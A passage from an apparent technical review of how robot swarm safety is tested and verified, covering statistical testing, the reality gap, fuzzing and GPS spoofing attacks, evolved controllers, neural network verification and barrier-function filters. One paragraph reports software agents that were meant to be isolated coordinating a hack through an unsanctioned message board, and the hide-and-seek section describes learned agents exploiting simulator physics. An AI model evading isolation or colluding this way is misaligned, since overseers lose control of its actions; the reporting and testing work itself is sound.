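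Even so, a proof can make those experiments more useful, because its assumptions show exactly what to test. Someone testing the relay drones would have to measure their radio range and the furthest they can move in one round, including in wind. If a gust can push a drone further than D, the proof no longer applies, however many flights have succeeded.

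## Testing in simulation and on real robots

Tests can show how often a swarm fails, but only if there are enough of them. In simulation, a tester can use statistical model checking, running the swarm many times with random starting positions and disturbances and checking each run against the specification. The share of runs that meet the specification estimates the probability of meeting it, within a margin of error. The tester doesn't have to list the swarm's possible states, so the method works for swarms far too large or detailed for exhaustive checking.

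### How many runs a claim needs

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives a number of runs that is always enough. To estimate a probability to within ε, with at most a chance δ of being further out, a tester needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 18,450 independent runs. Halving the margin quadruples that number. A swarm of 1,000 robots needs no more runs than a swarm of ten, because the formula doesn't include swarm size, but each run takes longer to compute.

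PRISM, the model checker that Konur and colleagues used for the foraging swarm, includes a method based on this bound. It also includes one based on the normal distribution, which can need far fewer runs. For a probability of around 5%, about 1,800 runs would give the same margin. But the normal approximation can be less accurate when there are few runs.

Many safety requirements forbid an event altogether, so the tester hopes to see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. When that chance is below 5%, a clean record is good evidence that the true rate is lower than p:

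| Runs without a failure | Failure rates excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | Above 45% |
| 10 | Above 26% |
| 59 | Above 5% |
| 299 | Above 1% |
| 2,995 | Above 0.1% |
| About 3 million | Above one in a million |

These figures assume that the runs are independent and sample the conditions the swarm will meet. A hundred robots in one run share the same weather and traffic jams, so for a requirement on the whole swarm they count as one sample. The tested conditions can also be too narrow. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) evaluates language models that manage ten simulated drones, with ten runs for each configuration. Every run starts identically, in clear and stable weather, so only the language model's output varies. Even if all ten runs succeeded, the failure rate under these conditions could still be as high as 26%.

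A failure rate also applies to a particular length of time. If a swarm has a 1% chance of failing in 200 seconds, a five-hour event contains 90 such periods. The chance of at least one failure is then about 60%, if the periods are independent.

### The cloakroom at three levels of realism

*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* shows what these numbers mean for a physical swarm. Five robots wander at random round an arena 3.7 metres square, looking for three carriers to take to a delivery area. A red zone of 85 by 185 centimetres covers a fire exit, and no robot may ever enter it. No more than one robot may be in an amber zone around it. The researchers ran trials of 200 seconds at three levels:

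- 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, where robots detect objects perfectly and carriers vanish on delivery;
- 10 trials in a detailed simulator, which models friction and collisions and runs the same code as the real robots;
- 5 trials with real robots, tracked by external cameras so that errors in the robots' own sensors could not bias the measurements.

Robots entered the red zone at all three levels. A single entry breaks the requirement, so five physical trials were enough to show that the swarm fails it. But five clean trials would have excluded only failure rates above about 45%. Excluding rates above 1% would take 299 clean trials, or nearly 17 hours of running time, plus the work of resetting the arena. The researchers say they ran only five because of the cost of physical tests. That is understandable in research, but 17 hours doesn't seem excessive for a swarm that will share a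 building with the public.

The violation was predictable without trials, because the robots had no information about the exit and the tape marking the zones was only for observers. The red zone takes up about 11% of the floor, so if five robots were scattered at random, at least one would be in it about 46% of the time, or roughly 90 seconds in every 200. The researchers propose placing a radio beacon at the exit, which the robots would avoid.

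The detailed simulation and the real robots disagreed about how long the zones were occupied:

| Average time per trial | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| One robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |

Some of this difference may be chance, since the robots move randomly and there were only ten trials of one kind and five of the other. How much is chance can't be determined from the averages alone. The cameras also lost sight of robots underneath carriers, so position data covered only 79% to 90% of the recorded time, and one robot went untracked for 22.8 seconds.

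The amber figures are even harder to compare. Under the paper's counting rule for the simulations, a robot in the red zone also counts as in the amber zone. The simulated amber times should therefore add up to at least 46 seconds, but they add up to 42.

### A formal model fitted to averages

The same researchers also built models of the cloakroom in PRISM. They averaged the data from all the trials in each simulator, sorted the probability of each robot state into five bands, and used 200 time steps. They then checked about 55 properties. In the model of the detailed simulation, a robot is in the red zone for 46 of the 200 steps, which matches the 46 seconds found earlier in that simulation.

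Unlike the grid models of the alpha algorithm, a model fitted to averages can't reveal runs that nobody has simulated, because its steps come from the simulated swarm's average behaviour rather than the robots' rules. It also can't distinguish robots that block the exit for 46 seconds in every trial from robots that block it for 92 seconds in half the trials and never in the rest. Predicting what six robots would do, or five robots in another room, would require new simulations.

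It does let the researchers check the same formal requirement against data from both simulators. For the simple one, the result was 14 steps out of 200. If that figure measures the same thing as the other, the time in the red zone rises from 14 to 46 to 73 seconds as the tests become more realistic. The model of the simple simulation also showed that robots were avoiding obstacles more often than they were searching, picking up or dropping off. This could lead to livelock, in which robots keep moving but get no work done. The researchers plan to add random time limits to the avoidance states. A count from the raw data would probably have revealed the problem too, but writing the requirement as a formula makes it easy to check again after a change.

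### Why real swarms differ from simulated ones

The reality gap is the difference between how a swarm behaves in simulation and how it behaves on real robots. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) surveys what causes the gap, how to remedy it and how to measure it for robots in general. For swarms, *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors* (2024) names three difficulties: individual robots have quirks, real physics is complicated, and researchers can't run experiments at scale.

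The same paper argues that because swarm trajectories are chaotic, even a detailed simulator won't give engineers enough confidence to transfer behaviour directly to real robots. This is convincing for individual paths, but less so for totals such as the number of robots in a doorway. The gap between simulation and reality therefore has to be measured in the quantity that the requirement limits. If the cloakroom requirement had allowed robots in the red zone for up to 60 seconds, the detailed simulation would have passed with 46 seconds and the real robots would have failed with 73 seconds.

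Sometimes a simulator leaves out part of the robot. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026), the real robots had a hardware protection layer that prevented collisions, and the simulated ones did not. In some missions the real robots slowed down and turned away, or stopped further apart than in simulation. In a mission that required controlled speed, they did better than in simulation. An assurer shouldn't assume that such a feature can only help, because robots that stop for one another collide less but may also stand still in front of an exit.

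Testers can narrow the gap by measuring real robots and putting the measurements into the simulator, and by running the same code in both. They can also vary uncertain quantities, such as friction and delay, from run to run, so that a good result doesn't depend on one guess. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) uses a further method, which makes the simulated robots deliberately less capable than the real ones:

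1. Measure what the real robots can do.
2. Build those measurements into the simulator, exaggerating effects that are hard to model, such as collisions.
3. Run experiments in simulation and adjust the robots or the simulator.
4. Repeat the experiments on real robots and adjust again.

This provides a margin if a less capable robot is also less safe, and whether it is depends on the requirement. Poor sensors make collisions more likely, so exaggerating their errors is cautious. But making the simulated robots slow might make collisions rarer and gentler than they would be in reality.

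### Searching for failures instead of sampling them

Random runs are an inefficient way to find rare failures. Fuzzing generates many test inputs, checks for failures and uses the results to choose the next inputs. Ordinary fuzzers favour inputs that make a program run code it hasn't run before. Jung, Ahad and colleagues explain in *SWARMFLAWFINDER* why this works badly for swarms. A robot's controller repeats the same code many times a second, so a few tests cover most of it, but the swarm's behaviour depends on the values that code processes.

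Their tool sends an intruding drone close to the swarm without hitting it. To measure the intruder's effect, the tool recalculates the drones' next positions at each moment with one object removed, either the intruder, an obstacle or a member of the swarm. Suppose removing the intruder would change a drone's next position by 3 metres and removing an obstacle would change it by 1 metre. The intruder then accounts for 75% of the influence on that drone and the obstacle for 25%. The tool tracks these shares over a whole mission and uses them to decide how much to change the next test. It makes a large change if the shares resemble those from an earlier test, and a small one if they are new, to explore similar tests.

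Jung and colleagues found 46 published swarm algorithms with source code, but only 26 would run, and only four of those both showed collective behaviour and allowed outside objects. Their tool found 42 flaws in these four, and the developers acknowledged all of them. One algorithm assigned tasks to crashed drones and waited for them indefinitely. Another measured the swarm's progress by the position of its centre, so the other drones could fly on while one was stuck behind a wall.

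In one of the algorithms, two repairs that each worked alone made the swarm prone to getting stuck when combined. One made drones wait for stragglers, and the other made them avoid obstacles more actively. With all the repairs in place, failed test missions fell from 1,554 to 104, and the remaining failures were all missions that stalled or ran slowly. After the researchers softened two of the repairs, 24 hours of searching found no failures. A swarm therefore needs a full retest after any change to its rules.

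Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, look for failures that start when a false satellite signal shifts one drone's calculated position by 5 or 10 metres. Other drones react to the position that drone reports and may hit an obstacle or one another. Yao and colleagues tested two controllers, both only in simulation. One is the flocking rule that Vásárhelyi and colleagues used to fly 30 drones outdoors without a collision (Yao and colleagues call it the Vicsek algorithm). The other uses artificial forces.

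Their first tool used the distance between a drone and an obstacle as its signal and adjusted the interference to reduce it. Their second compares the side on which a drone passes the obstacle with and without interference. If the side changes, some intermediate amount of interference should send the drone into the obstacle, and the tool finds that amount by repeatedly halving the range. No mission had a collision without interference. With it, the second tool found a failure in these shares of 100 missions:

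| Controller and position error | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flocking rule, 5 m | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| Flocking rule, 10 m | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| Artificial forces, 5 m | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| Artificial forces, 10 m | 75% | 99% | 100% |

The table doesn't show that the flocking rule is safer, because the missions that used it had one obstacle and the others had 14. The effect of swarm size is also partly due to density, since the larger swarms started in the same space as the smaller ones. The simulations had no wind or other environmental noise. Yao and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the route and the controller.

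The first tool found no failures in the artificial-force controller. It is designed to report missions in which it finds no failures as resilient, yet the second tool found failures in most of these missions. A tool may find no failures only because the search was poor, and such a result doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate the way a series of random runs without failures would.

*RSFuzz* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses near misses to guide its search for failures. It scores how far a swarm is from breaking limits on its distance from obstacles, speed, acceleration, spacing and progress towards the goal. It then moves an intruding drone to whichever candidate position lowers the score most. In tests of one algorithm with four drones, one of 50 undisturbed missions failed. When the intruder's target and position were random, 278 of 2,000 missions failed (14%), compared with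 1,803 (90%) under the guided search. Across three algorithms, 2% to 6% of undisturbed missions failed, compared with 52% to 99.9% under the guided search. The researchers also reproduced a collision using real drones. The highest failure rates come from a version in which the intruder can jump instantly from place to place, so some of those failures may be impossible in practice.

A search tends to find the kind of failure that its signal rewards. Zhou and colleagues' tool missed all three flaws that Jung and colleagues' tool had found in the same algorithm, which stalled or slowed the swarm. They explain that their signal emphasised obstacles, so drones crashed before they had time to get stuck. For spacing, their scoring formula as printed also takes the larger of two margins where it should take the smaller, which gives a high score to two drones that are about to touch. This may be a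 misprint, but an assessor relying on a search should check the signal as carefully as the results.

Wei, Timmis and Alexander (2017), in *Evolving Test Environments to Identify Faults in Swarm Robotics Algorithms*, searched for faults without an attacker by evolving the swarm's surroundings. A tester could search over wind, obstacles or starting positions in the same way, and then use sampling to find out how much a discovered failure matters. Suppose a search finds a kind of gust that makes a flock fail in 20% of runs, and weather records show that one flight in 1,000 meets such a gust. The gust then causes failures in 0.02% of flights. Random sampling would need about 500,000 runs to produce 100 of these failures, but about 500 runs with the gust would be enough.

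This calculation requires the frequency of the gust, and weather records don't give the frequency of an attack. Zhou and colleagues' 90% is the failure rate when an intruder who knows the controller keeps choosing harmful positions. Converting it into a failure rate in service would require guessing how often that will happen. For deliberate attacks, a tester can report the failures found, what the attacker needed to know and do, and how much searching it took to find them.

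## Judging controllers made by automatic design or learning

In automatic design, a person writes a formula that scores the swarm's performance, and a program tries many controllers in simulation and keeps those with the highest scores. Nobody has to solve the inverse problem of working out which local rule produces the wanted behaviour. But an assessor has less information, because a human designer can usually explain why each part of a rule is there, while the program produces only a controller and its score.

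*Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* distinguishes fully automatic design from semi-automatic design, in which a person looks at the result, changes the settings and restarts the search until satisfied. An assessor should ask how many attempts the designer discarded, because the best of 20 scores is probably partly due to luck. For example, when Vásárhelyi and colleagues simulated their winning settings for flocking drones again, the settings did worse on average.

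### Evolved networks and assembled modules

Much of the evidence comes from a laboratory at the Université libre de Bruxelles that compares methods on swarms of 20 e-pucks. One method, EvoStick, evolves a neural network. The network is very simple: it sets each wheel's speed from a sum of 24 sensor inputs, each multiplied by an adjustable number called a weight. Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2015), in *AutoMoDe-Chocolate*, describe the search:

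1. Generate 100 networks with random weights.
2. Simulate a swarm running each network ten times.
3. Keep the 20 best networks and replace the other 80 with randomly altered copies of them.
4. Repeat from the second step until the budget of simulations runs out.

The other method, AutoMoDe, assembles controllers from 12 modules that people wrote in advance. Six are behaviours: exploring, stopping, and moving towards or away from light or neighbours. The other six are conditions for switching between behaviours, such as reaching a black floor or having many neighbours. The search chooses up to four behaviours, connects them with conditions and tunes their settings. AutoMoDe's first version, Vanilla, generates controllers at random and drops the weaker ones as test results accumulate. A later version, Chocolate, repeats this process, each time generating new controllers that resemble the survivors.

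An AutoMoDe controller is a small state machine, so an engineer can read it and build a macroscopic model from it. An EvoStick controller has only 50 weights, but they are much harder to interpret.

### Comparisons with human designers

*An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled comparison of automatic and manual design for swarms. Five researchers, each with about two years' experience in the field, invented one task each, such as gathering in a shelter or spreading out while staying connected. Each then solved one other participant's task by writing code freely and another's by assembling AutoMoDe's modules by hand. They had four hours per task and could test only in simulation.

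EvoStick and Vanilla had 200,000 simulated runs per task, which took about 2 hours 20 minutes on a cluster with 400 processor cores. At two minutes of swarm time per run, the runs add up to about 278 days of operation. A person watching at normal speed could see 120 runs in four hours, although the researchers could speed up the simulator.

Each controller then ran ten times on the real robots without any changes. Across the five tasks, people using the modules did best and Vanilla came next. Both did significantly better than EvoStick and people coding freely. Francesca and colleagues had expected people to do best without restrictions.

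In the 2015 paper, Francesca and colleagues ran the module-based controllers again alongside new ones from Chocolate. Chocolate beat both Vanilla and the people using modules. It was the first automatic method shown to outperform a human designer of robot swarms, but under narrow conditions. One person made one attempt at each task with each manual method, and no one could adjust a controller after seeing it on a robot, as an engineer normally would. All five people programmed without restrictions on the first day and used modules on the second, so practice may explain part of the modules' advantage.

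More sophisticated ways of evolving networks didn't help. *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) tested nine methods, some of which also changed the network's structure. Each was run ten times on each of five missions. In simulation, the evolved controllers did about as well as Chocolate's, and sometimes better. On 20 real robots, all nine methods did significantly worse than Chocolate and at most slightly better than robots moving at random, and the differences seen between them in simulation disappeared.

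*On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments* (2018) uses the term "rank inversion" for cases where one controller does better in simulation and another does better on real robots. In *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, Ligot and Birattari (2022) collected 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies and compared 43,520 pairs. The simulator used for design picked the better controller in only 47% of the pairs, about as often as a coin toss would. Most of the controllers had only one run on real robots, so luck in that run would make even a perfect simulator wrong about some pairs. But the result means that a developer can't justify choosing a controller just by showing that it won in simulation.

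### Whether the search fits the simulator's errors

The Brussels researchers explain these results as overfitting, in which a search produces controllers that depend on details of the test conditions that don't hold elsewhere. Hasselmann and colleagues observed a likely example, in which simulated robots slid along walls and past one another but real ones tended to get stuck. A controller that relied on sliding could score well in simulation and then leave real robots bunched against a wall. A search restricted to a few modules is less free to produce such controllers.

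If this explanation is right, optimising a controller in simulation beyond some point should make it perform worse on real robots. Birattari, Delhaisse, Francesca and Kerdoncuff (2016) reported this effect and named it overdesign.

Ligot and Birattari tested a rival explanation, that the usual simulator was simply too inaccurate. They had an alternative simulator model that predicted real performance better. If the usual simulator was to blame, designing controllers in the alternative should have reduced the loss on real robots. They tried this with two missions, running each search ten times per mission in each simulator:

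| Search method | Simulator used for design | Average loss of performance on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | Usual | 29% |
| Chocolate | Alternative | 25% |
| EvoStick | Usual | 81% |
| EvoStick | Alternative | 86% |

The results depended heavily on the search method and only slightly on the simulator. This is good evidence for overfitting, although it comes from only two missions and one type of robot.

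Robots moving at random performed about the same in simulation and reality, but this is weaker evidence that the simulator is reasonably faithful than Hasselmann and colleagues suggest. They also report that the simulator's errors grow when robots crowd together. Random movement spreads robots out, so it rarely tests the simulator where it is least accurate.

The size of the search space can't be the whole explanation either. Some of Hasselmann and colleagues' networks had about 350 weights and others had 50, yet all performed about as well as random movement on real robots, though the larger ones may have had little room to do worse. AutoMoDe's modules also contain human knowledge. All its behaviours except stopping include obstacle avoidance, which an evolved network has to discover in a simulator that models contact with obstacles inaccurately. This could account for some of AutoMoDe's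 advantage even if the number of possible controllers didn't matter.

The loss also varies with the task and the robot. When robots had to spread out while staying connected, EvoStick was among the best methods on real robots, while Vanilla and the freely coded controller lost a lot of performance. *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms* (2023) found that EvoStick's controllers transferred from simulation to reality better on the Mercator robot than on the e-puck. An assessor therefore can't reject a controller just because it is an evolved network, or accept one just because it is built from modules.

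A second simulator can provide a cheap warning. Ligot and Birattari measured prediction error as

error = ((predicted score − real score) / real score)²

For evolved networks, the median error was almost 26 in the simulator used for design, which corresponds to a predicted score about six times the real one. In the alternative simulator, the median error fell to 1, or a predicted score double the real one. For modular controllers, the median error was about 0.1 in both simulators, or a predicted score roughly a third too high or too low. A large drop in predicted score between two simulators therefore suggests that a controller has overfitted.

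The second simulator was less useful for choosing between similar controllers. When the two controllers came from different families of methods, such as an evolved network and a modular design, it correctly predicted the better one 67% of the time, compared with 51% for the usual simulator. When both came from the same family, it did so only 46% of the time. A developer could use it to discard fragile designs, but would still need real robots to choose among the rest.

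### Training members together

In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually changes to increase that reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several controllers at once. This adds a difficulty, because each controller is part of the others' surroundings and keeps changing as it learns.

Suppose a robot in situation s takes action a while its partner takes action b. The chance that they end up in situation s′ is

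P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b P(s′ | s, a, b) π(b | s)

Here π(b | s) is the chance that the partner chooses b. When the partner learns, π changes, so the same action by the first robot has different consequences even though the physics is the same.

Take two robots that reach a doorway together, and suppose each can go or wait. Going earns 1 point if the other waits and loses 10 if both go, and waiting earns nothing. If the partner goes with probability q, going is worth

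(1 − q) − 10q = 1 − 11q

on average. If the partner goes 5% of the time, going is worth 0.45 points, so the robot learns to go more often. If the partner goes 20% of the time, going costs 1.2 points, so the robot learns to wait. Two robots learning together can keep reversing each other's lessons. They may also settle into an arrangement in which one always goes and the other always waits. That works until a user pairs two robots from separate training runs that have both learned to go.

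The best-known demonstration of how far this process can run is a simulated game of hide-and-seek. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, rewarded one team for staying out of sight and the other for finding it, in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move. Six phases followed:

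1. Seekers learned to chase and hiders to run away.
2. Hiders built shelters from boxes and walls.
3. Seekers used ramps to climb into the shelters.
4. Hiders moved the ramps out of reach or locked them in place before the seekers could use them.
5. Seekers climbed onto a box and rode it to the shelter.
6. Hiders locked the boxes in place as well.

The reward never mentioned shelters or ramps. Each successful strategy gave the other team a new problem to solve.

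Seekers could ride a box because the simulated physics let them push themselves along while standing on the box they were holding. In other versions of the game, hiders forced ramps out through the arena walls, and seekers used ramps to launch themselves into the air. A real robot could do none of this, but as with the evolved controllers, the search found behaviour that the simulator allowed.

A training period without new strategies is therefore weak evidence that a team has none left to discover. Someone who stopped training at the second phase could have concluded that hiders in a shelter were safe. An assessor could also use training as a test, by freezing a swarm's controller and training an opponent against it, much as a fuzzer tests a swarm with an intruding drone. The result would depend on how long the opponent trained and what its reward encouraged.

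*Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) combines multi-agent reinforcement learning with the evolution of neural networks to produce controllers for swarms that navigate by sight. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* instead uses general-purpose language models to manage ten drones. These models weren't trained on a reward written for the swarm, so an assessor can't examine one to see what behaviour training encouraged.

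In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated software agents at OpenAI that were meant to be isolated but coordinated a hack through an unsanctioned message board. The incident has little direct relevance to robots with small, fixed controllers, but it is a reason to test any claim that a swarm's members can't communicate, especially if language models control them.

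### Turning a network into a checkable model

To verify a learned controller, also called a policy, an engineer has to turn the network into mathematical constraints and combine them with a model of how the robots move. Many networks use neurons that compute

y = max(0, x)

where x is a weighted sum of inputs. The neuron is off when x is negative and on when x is positive.

One neuron is enough for a simple controller. Suppose two robots face each other at a distance of d metres and must never be closer than 1 metre. At each step, the first robot moves forward by k × max(0, d − 1). If the second robot stands still, the distance after the step, d′, satisfies

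d′ − 1 = (1 − k)(d − 1)

when the neuron is on. As long as k is at most 1, a distance of more than 1 metre never becomes less than 1 metre. When the neuron is off, the robot doesn't move. Checking both cases therefore proves the property for every starting distance of at least 1 metre and for any length of time.

A larger network needs an automatic solver. Let L and U be the lowest and highest values that x can take, with L below zero and U above it, and let z be a switch that is either 0 or 1. The solver can represent the neuron exactly with four inequalities:

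y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ Uz, y ≤ x − L(1 − z)

The constraints force y to equal x if z = 1 and to be zero if z = 0. The engineer then uses the solver to search for any combination of values that breaks the specification. If none exists, the model meets the specification.

Each neuron adds a switch, and m switches have up to 2ᵐ combinations. The solver needs a new copy of every network for each time step, so ten robots with 50 neurons each, followed for 20 steps, need 10,000 switches. A solver can usually rule out most combinations, but the problem still grows quickly. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2023), a survey, describes neural network verification as generally intractable beyond a few hundred neurons, and joining all the robots' states into one large problem as generally impractical.

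Memory makes verification harder because a network with memory can act differently in two identical situations. The model therefore has to include the remembered values as well as the robots' positions. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) lists four common limits of earlier methods: they handle only one agent, check only a fixed period, ignore uncertainty in the environment, or require networks without memory. Each earlier method it discusses has at least two of these limits. Its own method is for several agents with memory in an uncertain environment, provided that straight-line pieces can describe the whole system, as they can for the neuron above.

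### Approximations that make checking cheaper

A verifier can reduce the computation by dropping the switch and letting the neuron's output take any value in a region that includes the correct one. If x can range from −1 to 1, the smallest such region with straight sides allows an output of up to 0.5 when x = 0, although the real output is 0. A proof for the larger region also covers the real network, but the extra outputs can cause false alarms, and they accumulate through the network's layers and over many time steps.

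*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) deals with robots that have learned to send messages. It trains a decision tree, a series of simple tests leading to an action, to imitate the robots' neural network, and then verifies the tree instead of the network. It also divides the swarm into pairs in a way that takes communication into account. The paper accepts what it describes as a small approximation gap between the tree and the network so that the method can handle more agents.

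Even small differences between the tree and the network can matter for safety. Suppose the tree chooses the same action as the network 99% of the time. Five robots that each make ten decisions a second make 10,000 decisions in 200 seconds, and the tree would differ from the network on about 100 of them. These differences could also occur mainly in rare emergencies. A proof about the tree covers the real swarm only if the swarm runs the tree, or if the engineer can show that none of the differences could break the specification.

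*Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (2024) divides the problem into pairs without replacing the networks. For each pair, the method works backwards from a collision:

1. Define the set of positions in which the two agents are colliding.
2. Calculate a region containing every position from which they could be colliding one step later.
3. Check that this region lies entirely inside the collision set.

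If the check succeeds for a pair of agents, no collision-free position leads to a collision in one step, and therefore none does in any number of steps. If it succeeds for every pair, the whole system is safe in the model. Two networks of 50 neurons each need only 100 switches for one step, and a computer can check the pairs separately. The number of pairs grows from 45 for ten agents to 4,950 for 100. If all the agents are identical and each pair's motion depends only on their relative position, one check should cover every pair.

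The paper demonstrates the method with up to ten agents, which is small for a swarm. The method's condition is also hard to meet for machines with momentum. If two drones are 10 centimetres apart and closing at 8 metres per second, they haven't collided yet, but no controller could prevent the collision. The engineer would have to include speed in the model and also treat as unsafe any state in which a collision is already unavoidable.

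Checking drones in pairs also leaves out the effect of a third drone. A drone may avoid each of two neighbours when it meets them separately, but swerve away from one into the other when it meets both. Each check includes only the two drones' controllers, so the guarantee holds in a crowded swarm only if other neighbours can't change the pair's behaviour in ways the model omits.

### Fixed partners and partners that adapt

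Even a perfect proof for a pair depends on what the partner does. Return to the two robots that must stay at least 1 metre apart, and let both move towards each other using the same type of controller, with settings k₁ and k₂. The distance after one step now satisfies

d′ − 1 = (1 − k₁ − k₂)(d − 1)

The pair is safe as long as k₁ + k₂ is at most 1. A robot with k = 0.6 is safe with a stationary partner or with one that has k = 0.4. The same controller is unsafe with a partner that also has k = 0.6, because if the two start 2 metres apart, one step brings them within 0.8 metres of each other.

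A guarantee for fixed partners applies only to particular versions of the controllers. If a partner keeps learning in service, the guarantee may lapse the next time that partner updates. An ordinary software update can also make the guarantee lapse, because for a while some robots will run the new controller and others the old one. With three versions in service, there are six kinds of pair to check, including pairs with the same version. The safety case should therefore include a record of which version each robot is running.

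If the partners adapt, an engineer can instead verify each robot against a limit on what the others may do. If every robot must keep k at or below 0.5, any two of them are safe together, whatever values they learn within that limit. This is called assume-guarantee reasoning, because each robot relies on the others to keep to the limit and must keep to it too. The limit reduces performance somewhat, because a robot whose partner never moves could safely use k = 1 but must stay at or below 0.5 in case the partner starts moving.

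No controller can be safe with every possible partner, because a partner that can approach faster than the robot can retreat can always force a collision in open space. The guarantee therefore has to include a limit on the partner's behaviour, and something has to enforce that limit while the robots are learning. A reward that only discourages higher values of k would not be enough, since a learner may still choose them if other rewards outweigh the penalty.

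## Enforcing safety limits during operation

A program on each robot can enforce such a limit by checking every command before it reaches the motors. This filter passes safe commands on unchanged and replaces unsafe commands with safe ones. An assurer then has to verify the filter and the data it relies on, but doesn't have to predict what the swarm will do, even if the controller that issues the commands was learned, evolved or badly written.

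### Control barrier functions

Many filters use a control barrier function, which is a function h of the system's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −κ(h)

Here κ is an increasing function with κ(0) = 0, such as κ(h) = 0.5h. Far from the limit, h is large and is allowed to fall quickly. Close to the limit it may fall only slowly, and at h = 0 not at all, so a system that starts safe stays safe.

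For example, a robot that can change speed instantly might have to stay at least 1 metre from a wall. If d is its distance from the wall, then h = d − 1, and driving straight at the wall at speed v makes h fall at rate v. With κ(h) = 0.5h, the condition becomes v ≤ 0.5(d − 1). The robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second when it is 5 metres away, but only 1 metre per second when it is 3 metres away. If its controller commands 1.5 metres per second at 3 metres, the filter reduces the speed to 1 metre per second.

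A robot among many others has several conditions to satisfy at once, so the filter solves a small optimisation problem many times a second:

minimise Σ |uᵢ − ûᵢ|², subject to every barrier condition and the limits of the motors

Here ûᵢ is the command that robot i's controller outputs, and uᵢ is the command the robot carries out. If the controllers' commands already satisfy every condition, the filter leaves them unchanged.

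### A barrier against collisions

Real robots can't stop instantly. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, derived a barrier that allows for braking:

1. Two robots are a distance D apart and closing at speed s. They can brake at a₁ and a₂, and must stay at least Dₛ apart.
2. If both brake fully, they stop closing after s/(a₁ + a₂) seconds. The gap shrinks by s²/(2(a₁ + a₂)) in that time.
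3. The remaining gap must be at least Dₛ, so D − s²/(2(a₁ + a₂)) ≥ Dₛ.
4. Solving for s gives the highest safe closing speed, and h is the difference between that speed and the actual one:

h = √(2(a₁ + a₂)(D − Dₛ)) − s

Only speed along the line between the robots counts, so two robots can pass each other quickly side by side.

Suppose two drones are 12 metres apart, must stay at least 2 metres apart, and can each brake at 4 m/s². Together they brake at 8 m/s² and have 10 metres in which to stop, so they can safely approach each other at up to √(2 × 8 × 10) ≈ 12.6 metres per second. At 12 metres per second, braking takes 9 metres and leaves a gap of 3 metres.

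Wang and colleagues use κ(h) = γh³, where γ sets how late the filter steps in. For these drones flying head-on, with γ = 1, the filter demands this much braking from the pair:

| Closing speed | h | Combined braking required |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 2.6 | None |
| 11 m/s | 1.6 | 2.5 m/s² |
| 12 m/s | 0.6 | 7.3 m/s² |
| 12.6 m/s | 0 | 8 m/s², the maximum |

The filter intervenes as late as possible, and then needs nearly all the available braking. This leaves little room for delay, which the derivation doesn't include. If the drones continue at 12 metres per second for 0.2 seconds before they react, they are 9.6 metres apart and the highest safe speed has fallen below theirs, to 11.0. Full braking would then leave a gap of only 0.6 metres.

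A designer can allow for a delay of τ seconds by adding the distance covered in that time:

sτ + s²/(2(a₁ + a₂)) ≤ D − Dₛ

With a delay of 0.2 seconds, drones 12 metres apart can approach each other at up to 11.1 metres per second. With the one-second delay that Vásárhelyi and colleagues simulated for their flock, the limit is 7.0 metres per second. Both figures assume that neither drone speeds up during the delay.

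### Sharing the braking between members

One computer could solve the optimisation for the whole swarm, but the computation grows quickly with the number of robots. In Wang and colleagues' tests on a laptop, a central calculation for 100 robots took 238 milliseconds per update, compared with 8 milliseconds when each robot solved only its own problem.

Two robots can meet a shared safety condition without exchanging commands if each meets a share proportional to its braking power. Robot 1's share is a₁/(a₁ + a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the two robots' maximum braking decelerations. If one drone can brake at 6 m/s² and the other at 2 m/s², a combined requirement of 7.3 m/s² becomes 5.5 m/s² for the first and 1.8 m/s² for the second.

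Each robot can also ignore robots beyond a certain distance. For drones with a top speed of 8 metres per second and the settings above, Wang and colleagues' formula gives a distance of about 23 metres. A drone that can't detect its neighbours at that range needs a lower top speed or a larger γ. A larger γ makes the filter act later, so it can tolerate even less delay.

A robot has to account for how hard its neighbour can brake. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) describes a method in which robots estimate this from local measurements, and demonstrates it with one large robot and three small ones.

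The guarantee fails if a neighbour doesn't do its share of the braking. Suppose one of the two drones closing at 12 metres per second holds its course and speed. The other needs 18 metres to stop them closing but has only 12, so they reach the 2-metre safety distance still closing at 8 metres per second. If the uncooperative drone accelerates towards the other at 4 m/s², as a hijacked one might, it cancels out the other drone's braking.

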